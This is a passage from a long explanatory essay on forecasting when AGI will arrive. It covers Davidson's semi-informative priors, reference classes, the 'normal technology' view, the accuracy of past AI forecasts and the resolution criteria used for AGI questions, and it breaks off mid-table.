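That figure looks reasonable, but the rule gives absurd results for the early years. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and 91% within ten. The results also depend on the length of a trial, which they shouldn't. The ten-year figure becomes 99% with monthly trials and 83% with two-year trials. And someone who assigned a 20% chance in 1956 to AGI being impossible, and otherwise followed Laplace, would by now be about 95% sure that it was impossible, only because the rule had made early success so likely.

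### A more realistic starting chance

Davidson keeps the method but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, written here as 1/k. Laplace's rule is the case where *k* is 2. With a larger *k*, we imagine one success in *k* extra trials instead of one in two. After *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(n + k), and the same cancelling gives:

chance of success within *m* more years = 1 − (n + k − 1) / (n + k + m − 1)

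Setting *k* to 300 lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 25% to 6%. The formula gives an even chance of success within the first *k* − 1 years, so a forecaster who picks 300 is assuming that in 1956 AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

The forecaster must also decide when serious attempts began. Besides 1956, Davidson considers 2000, because computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around 2000. Another candidate is 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin and the current approach quickly became popular.

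| Start of serious attempts | Failed years by end of 2026 | k = 2 | k = 100 | k = 300 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 25% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| 2000 | 26 | 47% | 16% | 7% | 2% |
| 2012 | 14 | 62% | 18% | 7% | 2% |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still put the chance of the same event at 2% and 62%. The start date matters a great deal only when *k* is small. Seventy years of failure reduce an annual chance of 1/2 to 1/72, but reduce 1/300 only to 1/370, because seventy years without success is unsurprising for a project that always looked likely to take centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is weak evidence against its arriving soon. Anyone who gets a very low figure from this method must have started with a very low chance.

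People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so the base rate could include thousands more years of failure. If Davidson starts counting in 5000 BC, with *k* at 100, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.9% to 0.2%. Because an ancient year was much less of an attempt at AGI than a modern one, Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress. Depending on the weighting, the years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% or 5%.

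### Where the starting chance comes from

The formula doesn't determine *k*, so setting it still requires choosing a reference class. Davidson uses four classes, and the last column below shows the formula's result for each one's first-year chance, counting from 1956.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious research field | 11 successes, with a median of 75 years | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 1% to 17% |
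| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Very few should arrive in any one decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Below 12%, perhaps below 6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 | Below 11% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AI Impacts' data on how long they stay unsolved | 1/170 | 9% |

Davidson considers the research goals most relevant, but a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so the optimistic end of that range should be lowered. The second class helps show when an estimate is too high. If researchers were pursuing ten transformative technologies and each had a 1% chance of arriving each year, about one would arrive every decade, which is more than Davidson expects.

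The conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. A base rate holds only while the conditions behind it last, and the rate at which conjectures are solved may be out of date now that AI solves long-standing open problems.

Even the class with only two members gives no definite rate. If the two transformations are farming and industry, they happened within roughly 10,000 years, which is a rate of one per 5,000 years. Davidson assumes that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress, and gets a limit of 1/130 per year. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 40, although they rest on the same pair of events.

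Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak, favours a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and settles on about 1/300. Someone else could reasonably choose a figure three or more times higher or lower.

### Counting research and computing power instead of years

Researchers do far more work on AI in a year now than they did in 1966, so it is odd to count each calendar year as one trial. Davidson also counts each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done as one trial. If that total grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth rate for US research between 1930 and 2014, each year contains about four trials. If it grows by 11%, Davidson's central estimate for AI, each year contains more than ten. At that rate, a year of AI research counts for about two and a half years of research in a typical field.

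Another option is to count each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. The table gives Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

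Davidson combined these methods, allowed some chance that AGI is impossible, and put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His estimates ranged from 1% to 18% for 2036 and from 5% to 35% for 2100. Given that AGI hadn't arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%.

The computing figures are out of date. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI passed that amount with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If spending keeps growing, there will be more trials before 2036 than Davidson assumed, which raises the estimate, but more trials have also already failed, which lowers it.

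### What the calculation leaves out

Davidson asks us to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. This person wouldn't know what AI programs could do, such as play draughts or prove theorems. The experts on the LEAP panel have seen what current systems can do, so their estimate of 80% doesn't contradict Davidson's estimate of 20% by 2100.

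The base rate is a starting estimate that other evidence should change. Suppose someone thinks AI's progress since 2020 is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2050 as in one where it doesn't. That multiplies the odds by ten, so a starting chance of 6% becomes 39%, and 25% becomes 77%. The starting estimate still makes a large difference, and nobody can measure whether the right multiplier is ten, two or fifty. Much of the argument over benchmarks and time horizons is about how large the multiplier should be.

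A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to Davidson's model, objects that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning and calls the result "useless". Davidson grants that a constant yearly chance is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but doubts that this matters much by now. In one variation of the model, AGI requires several independent breakthroughs. If the chance of success in the first hundred years stays the same, the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred, because success becomes less likely in the early years and more likely in later ones. This answers the complaint about 1957 well, but the variation also assumes that we have no idea how many breakthroughs remain, so someone with strong evidence that several remain should estimate a lower chance.

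A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposes a reference class of everyone who ever wonders when AGI will come, instead of a class of technologies. If the number of such people grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them will live during the last doubling, so a person who wonders today should expect AGI fairly soon. However, people who wondered in 1985 could have reasoned the same way. The argument implies that the early ones will be wrong, but nobody can use it to tell whether they are early.

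### Electricity and slow diffusion

Electric motors appeared in the 1880s, but factories saw little gain in productivity until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

This is the main analogy in Narayanan and Kapoor's work on AI as a "normal technology", according to a summary of their widely read 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that even if AI's abilities advance quickly, the economic effects depend on organisations restructuring themselves, which takes decades. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Narayanan's slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, ask how soon AI's transformative effects will unfold and give the answer "Over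 decades."

If AI followed electricity's timetable of about 40 years, the big economic gains would come around 2052 counting from 2012, or 2062 counting from the launch of ChatGPT. But this is a base rate for economic effects, whereas most versions of the claim are about what AI can do. Factories took a long time to make good use of electric motors, even though the motors could already do a steam engine's job.

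The essay, a leading argument for slow change, may be compatible with the claim that AI will outsmart humans "within decades". *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer* reads Narayanan's comments as predicting a gradual path to AGI, or something very much like it, over the next few decades, though the post's author worries about having misunderstood the view.

Economists also distinguish between what AI can do and how it affects the economy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. On average, economists saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet every group's median forecast was for the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, only slightly faster than official projections. Economists explained their forecasts by citing base rates, slow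 adoption and the history of general-purpose technologies.

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists still expected the economy to grow only 3.5% a year by 2050, a rate with precedents after the Second World War. The experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A person can therefore accept the claim about AI's abilities and still use electricity as a guide to AI's economic effects.

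Those who expect faster change reply that electricity needed power stations, wires and new buildings, while AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. This difference is real, but counting users can make work seem to have changed more than it has. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish emails counts as a user but may otherwise work as before, much like the factory owner who bought one big motor and kept the old belts.

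Unlike an electric motor, AI might also help to deploy itself. A capable enough AI could connect itself to a company's records, rewrite its procedures and train its staff, though regulators and cautious customers could still cause delays. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, producing models so capable that estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter. If that happens, electricity will have been a poor guide. But the base rate was supposed to help us judge whether it will happen, so this reply needs support from other evidence, such as METR's findings at Anthropic.

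*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer* raises a different doubt, that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, and if machines take over that too, it is hard to say what work people would move to next. This is a good reason to distrust past technologies as a guide to what will happen to jobs, but it has no bearing on how soon such machines will exist.

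### How often does technology jump?

Even if most technologies improve gradually, a forecaster might ask how often one improves suddenly. AI Impacts, the project behind the surveys of AI researchers, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical trends. It found ten events that each brought at once what would have taken more than a century at the previous rate of progress. They include the first nuclear weapons, which were far more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

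Large jumps are therefore possible but rare in any given year, since some of the trends cover centuries. They are probably even rarer in technology as a whole, because AI Impacts picked many of the trends in the hope of finding jumps. This rarity is a reason not to expect a sudden leap to superintelligence next year without specific evidence. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the claim about the coming decades, because AI wouldn't need to jump ahead of its trend. If METR's trend for software tasks continues, AI would reach year-long tasks by the early 2030s.

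### Should anyone act on such numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think some questions about AI have no suitable reference class. They consider estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction too unreliable for governments to use. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a trusted theory or a record of good forecasts. Past cases don't help because nothing similar has happened, and comparisons with the Industrial Revolution or the extinction of animals don't help predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI. There is no reliable theory either. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but AI's future depends on technology and politics.

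The remaining option is the forecaster's track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor say it doesn't help with very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who matches the first except that they never go below 1%. Using the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell with confidence which is better. Experts' estimates also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

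The argument's objection about reference classes applies to AI outsmarting humans by 2050, because Davidson's four classes produce a usable range only after a series of judgments that another careful person could make differently. The objection about rare events mostly doesn't apply, since few forecasters put the chance anywhere near one in a million, and the Brier score easily distinguishes a 6% forecast from a 62% one once the outcome is known.

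Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess "dressed up" as a number doesn't provide one. They don't object to such forecasts in research or private decisions. Among government restrictions, they worry in particular about limits on releasing AI models openly, which would be certain to burden some people in order to avoid a speculative harm.

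The usual reply is that a government acts on some probability even if it refuses to name one. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would save $20 billion if AGI arrives by 2050. On expected cost alone, it is worth funding if the chance of AGI by then is above 5%. A government that turns it down to save money is acting as if the chance were lower. The lack of a good reference class also weakens confident claims that a precaution would do more harm than good. These points count against the idea that doing nothing is neutral, but they don't justify any particular probability. A guess is no better supported for being left unstated, and stating it lets critics examine it.

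Governments could also plan without agreeing on a probability. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first settling how likely it is. They suggest deciding in advance which signs would force a review of plans, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects by itself. But planners can't prepare for everything, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't spend much time worrying about alien invasions. Planners therefore still need a rough sense of how likely an event is.

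In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. "Belief" measures the evidence for an event, and "Plausibility" is 1 minus the evidence against it. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, but that wouldn't show how much they don't know.

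Similarly, an expert who gives an AI catastrophe a 25% chance may have strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either. Lohn shows that with almost no evidence, the Belief could be 0.1% and the Plausibility 99.7%. These two numbers describe the expert's ignorance better than 25% does, but a government can't use them to decide whether to fund the $1 billion programme, because the 5% threshold lies between them.

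A rough base rate may be enough to decide on that programme. It is worth paying for at a starting chance of 6%, 25% or 62%, and only someone whose estimate was near 2% would refuse. If the programme would save just $3 billion, the threshold for paying would be 33%, and the decision would depend on whether the forecaster had started counting in 1956 or 2012.

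## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

A forecaster with no good reference class can still point to a record of accurate predictions, and many old AI forecasts can now be checked. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000, programs would pass for human 30% of the time in short typed conversations. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop expected ten scientists to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses the Dartmouth prediction and four other famous ones.

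Both predictions were too early. Turing's was out by at most 25 years, since GPT-4.5 easily beat that rate in 2025. But people tend to remember bold failures, so a few famous examples don't show how forecasters did in general.

### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a more systematic collection of predictions. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, so "between 2020 and 2060" counted as 2040. He did not adjust dates given for superintelligence or for machines somewhat below human level, so the collection mixes several milestones.

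Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, and the dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

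Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) that Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had made a mistake in separating experts from non-experts. Their published data had no column for whether someone was an expert. They seem to have used a column for how the person had arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" could mean an expert's unexplained hunch or an outsider's reliance on experts. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

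Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by what the forecasters did for a living.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. The difference doesn't show whose predicted dates are more accurate, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

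Forecasters' habit of predicting human-level AI in "about twenty years" is weaker evidence of incompetence than it seems. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, a twenty-year forecast made in 2012 will have been exactly right, even though the same forecast was wrong whenever it was made between 1950 and 2000.

Armstrong and Sotala made a better argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades for that feedback.

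### Why old technology forecasts are hard to mark

Forecasts of technology in general offer a larger record. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) looks back at a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel that Richard Albright assembled in the early 2000s judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half in other fields. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, although computing was probably easier to predict than most things because chips got cheaper at a steady rate throughout the period.

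Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. Its employee Luke Muehlhauser reviewed several studies of past forecasts and commissioned another, but concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether Deep Blue counts, since it played chess better than any human but could do nothing else. Precise forecasts can be hard to score fairly too. In 1972, someone predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong makes this a miss, though it was a good estimate to make 28 years ahead.

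Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check how well calibrated they were. Muehlhauser adds that a forecaster can get a high score by choosing easy questions, so a good study compares forecasters with a simple rule, such as assuming that the present trend continues. Few of the old studies allow this comparison.

### Since 2022, most forecasters have been too slow

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided most of these problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 specialists and superforecasters put probabilities on precise questions. Of the 172 questions, 38 have since closed. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that on four questions about AI, the participants had thought the actual outcome unlikely.

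| What AI did better at than expected | Chance specialists gave the outcome | Chance superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% received a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The specialists' forecast of 8.6% received 0.84, which is only slightly better.

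All four questions depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who misjudged that in 2022 would have missed on all four. The results are therefore closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. Treating the questions as independent would make the results about 65 times as likely on the specialists' figures as on the superforecasters', which overstates the evidence in the specialists' favor.

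The participants expected green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to progress much faster than they did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

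Another group forecast AI progress more accurately a few years later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a public survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Many were fairly junior AI professionals, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
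| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half, though the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. They overestimated how worried the public would become.

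In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rough rule was that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Todd also made forecasts, several of which underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he joined the LEAP panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on the main set of FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been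 too high.

One of the panel's misses shows how forecasters can fall behind a trend. On 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what it would be at the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

Growth in the horizon from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's estimate in early 2025. If the horizon doubled every four months, the faster rate since 2023, it would reach a little over six hours by the end of December, close to the six Todd had predicted. He says his earlier forecasts were too low because he often put them halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that if a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the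 same amount of progress may later take it from 10% to 20%, not just to 12%.

### A proof 28 years ahead of the median

Forecasters made their worst errors about mathematics. According to Todd, researchers' median estimate in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

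AI solved two of them within two years. In September 2026, OpenAI said that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a computer-checked proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem (Linford, 2026, *A Swarm of 10,000 AI Agents Solved Navier-Stokes*). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

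Hardly anyone disputes that result, which is unusual for a forecast about AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and a computer has checked every step. The proof could still have been worthless if Alpöge's formal statement differed from the real hypothesis or if the checking program had a fault. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both problems within a day by comparing the statement with one that experts had already vetted and running the proof through several independently written checkers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

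Other forecasters were closer than the 2024 survey but still expected a longer wait. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and only a 10% chance by 2027. Todd's own figure was 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected AI to do this kind of mathematics so soon, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

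The wording of a question matters even when the proof is beyond doubt. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035, though from only 17 forecasters. It requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude for months. The Riemann proof therefore settles LEAP's question but not Metaculus's. A question about when AI would explain such a proof to mathematicians would also still be open, since the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

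Even if the wording is read strictly, though, the 2054 median was too late. OpenAI's agents seem to have worked with much less guidance, and in October the company released 377 more mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody can schedule. They distinguished "grind", which takes predictable amounts of work and money, from insight, which doesn't. They guessed from the problem's age that a solution probably wasn't near. That guess was reasonable, since after 153 years without a proof, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 14/168, or about 8%, for the next 14 years. But with a large enough budget, thousands of AI agents may now be able to try enough approaches to solve some problems that used to require insight.

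### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's record points the other way, with one hit and four misses. The misses include Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human and three others:

- Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.
- Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

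The site grades Hinton's forecast by employment. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, so his advice to stop training them was clearly bad. But he based that advice on a claim about how well machines would read scans, which employment doesn't measure. A mark of "missed" also doesn't show how late something is. If AI writes 90% of code a year after the deadline, the forecast gets the same mark as if it never does.

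The single hit has a similar problem. The site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, with predicting in a bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But Yudkowsky had put the chance at at least 16%, and Christiano at about 8%. The medal is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, because he had thought it at least twice as likely as Christiano did, but it doesn't show that he expected it.

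*AI 2027* is a better test of optimistic forecasts because it made so many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 by pace, where 100% means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted. Their overall figure of 65%, later about 75%, combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue rate, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

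The estimate of the overall pace also depends on how the graders average the predictions. They averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. For METR's time horizon, progress was 104% as fast as the writers' model implied but 66% as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

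Any date calculated from the grade depends on these choices. The scenario came out in April 2025 and its main events end in December 2027, 32 months later. At 65% of the pace, those 32 months become 49, which gives May 2029. At 75% the date is late 2028, and at 84% it is mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect the pace to stay constant, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow before AI began to speed up research.

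Forecasters who expected little economic change have been right so far. In March 2025 Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and there have been no large effects on GDP or employment. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost everyone expected, so customers must find the models useful for something, even if the effect is still small relative to the whole economy.

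### How the selection decides the verdict

Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction of its date that can be checked will be wrong, however good forecasters are on average. Most of the forecasters who might turn out to be right chose dates that are still in the future, so their predictions can't be checked yet. A list of failed predictions is therefore weak evidence that AI forecasts are hype.

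Judging forecasts only by events that have already happened creates the opposite bias. Suppose that in 2019 forecasters expected eleven milestones to all be reached in 2030, and the milestones actually arrive one at a time, every two years from 2020 to 2040. The forecasts are right on average. But by the end of 2026 only four milestones have been reached, each between four and ten years early. Anyone who scored only those four would conclude that forecasters had expected progress to be far too slow.

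The 2054 forecast for mathematics partly belongs in this category. AI Impacts asks researchers about dozens of tasks, and Todd picked one that they had got very wrong. A fair test would also include the tasks that AI still can't do.

The fairest evidence comes from questions chosen in advance and tied to a fixed date, as in the 2022 tournament and the survey about 2025. Forecasters in the tournament greatly underestimated AI progress. Survey respondents underestimated it on two of the five benchmarks, overestimated it on one and were almost exactly right on the other two. So forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI, but this tendency is weaker among people who already expected fast progress, and weaker than the mathematics alone would suggest.

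### From two years to decades, and from mathematics to everything

It would be convenient if the people who were right about 2025 could tell us about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute checked for something like this in the tournament and found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. The most accurate quarter didn't consistently favour either side. (Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so they may not have tested the relevant skill.)

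The survey about 2025, which asked only about AI, gave a similar result. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

According to Epoch AI, people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Ege Erdil and Eli Lifland, for example, predicted very different dates for AGI, largely because Erdil thought benchmarks were a poorer guide to it than Lifland did. If a benchmark result has a 50% chance under one theory and a 45% chance under its rival, observing that result favours the first theory by a factor of only 1.11. Even ten independent results like that would favour it by less than three to one.

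Long-range forecasts on other subjects have had mixed results. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to predict world politics up to 25 years ahead. Muehlhauser found that accuracy in Tetlock's early results fell towards chance after three to five years, but by less than people often say. In the results for longer periods, which Tetlock and colleagues published in 2023, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Some questions therefore stay partly predictable for decades, but nobody knows whether questions about AI are among them.

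We also can't simply correct long-range forecasts for past errors. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a major mathematical proof to take about 30 years, but it took less than two, so they were off by a factor of roughly 15. The 2023 survey predicted a 24-year wait for high-level machine intelligence. Dividing that wait by 15 would put its arrival in 2025, which is already wrong. Todd's rule for company leaders makes a smaller correction, but its range becomes wide over long periods. If "six months" means six to 18 months, then "20 years" means 20 to 60 years.

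Most of the forecasts that underestimated AI concern mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. The overestimates in AI Forecast Ledger's list mostly concern whole jobs. The underestimates therefore give little reason to expect faster progress in jobs such as nursing, which the claim about "virtually everything" also covers.

The recent record still weakens some reasons for expecting a long wait. Someone who gave AI a low chance of outsmarting humans by 2050 because original mathematics seemed decades away should now raise that chance. Someone whose estimate was low because of doubts about robots and physical work has much less reason to change it. The tournament also gives some support to extending past trends, which did better than most individual forecasters. But the questions covered only a few years, and many were about things that change slowly.

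### What forecasters stand to gain

Armstrong and Sotala considered a cynical explanation for why forecasters often predict that AI is 15 to 25 years away. A researcher who gives such a date seems to be working on something important, and nobody can prove the date wrong during the researcher's career. They also tested the idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives because they hope it will save them from death. The data didn't support this idea, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

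When company leaders forecast rapid AI progress, they also promote their companies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that he avoided dwelling on AI's benefits partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists, and because too much "talking your book" (promoting what you profit from) is bad for the soul. Yet by Todd's account, the leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters, who had less financial interest in the outcome. The leaders may know more because they see unreleased models. A financial interest is a good reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

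Contests and publicity can reward exaggeration even when nobody is selling anything. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 20% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten say 20%, they tie, and each has a one-in-ten chance of winning a draw. If one of them says 60% instead, that person wins if the event happens, a one-in-five chance. Exaggerating doubles the chance of winning, although it worsens the forecaster's expected score from 0.16 to 0.32. A commentator who hopes to become famous for one daring prediction has a similar incentive.

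Scoring every forecast and rewarding forecasters for their average score would remove that temptation, but only for questions that close soon enough for the reward to matter. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the best-known long-range studies had apparently never checked the forecasts. A forecaster who gives a date of 2050 today can expect praise or criticism for it this week, but will have to wait 24 years for a score, and by then people may have forgotten the forecast.

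## Could the claim be tested before its deadline?

Nobody can mark a forecast for 2050 wrong until 2050 has ended, but forecasters can ask easier questions with earlier deadlines. They can also name events that would make the claim more or less likely. Either way, they need resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened, and these have proved hard to write for AGI.

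### How do forecasters settle a question about AGI?

About 1,900 people have answered Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and about 1,800 have answered an easier version about "weakly general" AI. Metaculus is a website that collects and scores forecasts. Each version has four tests. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists those in the weak version, and Manifold's copy of the strong question gives the others in full. (Manifold is a site where people bet play money.)

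| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
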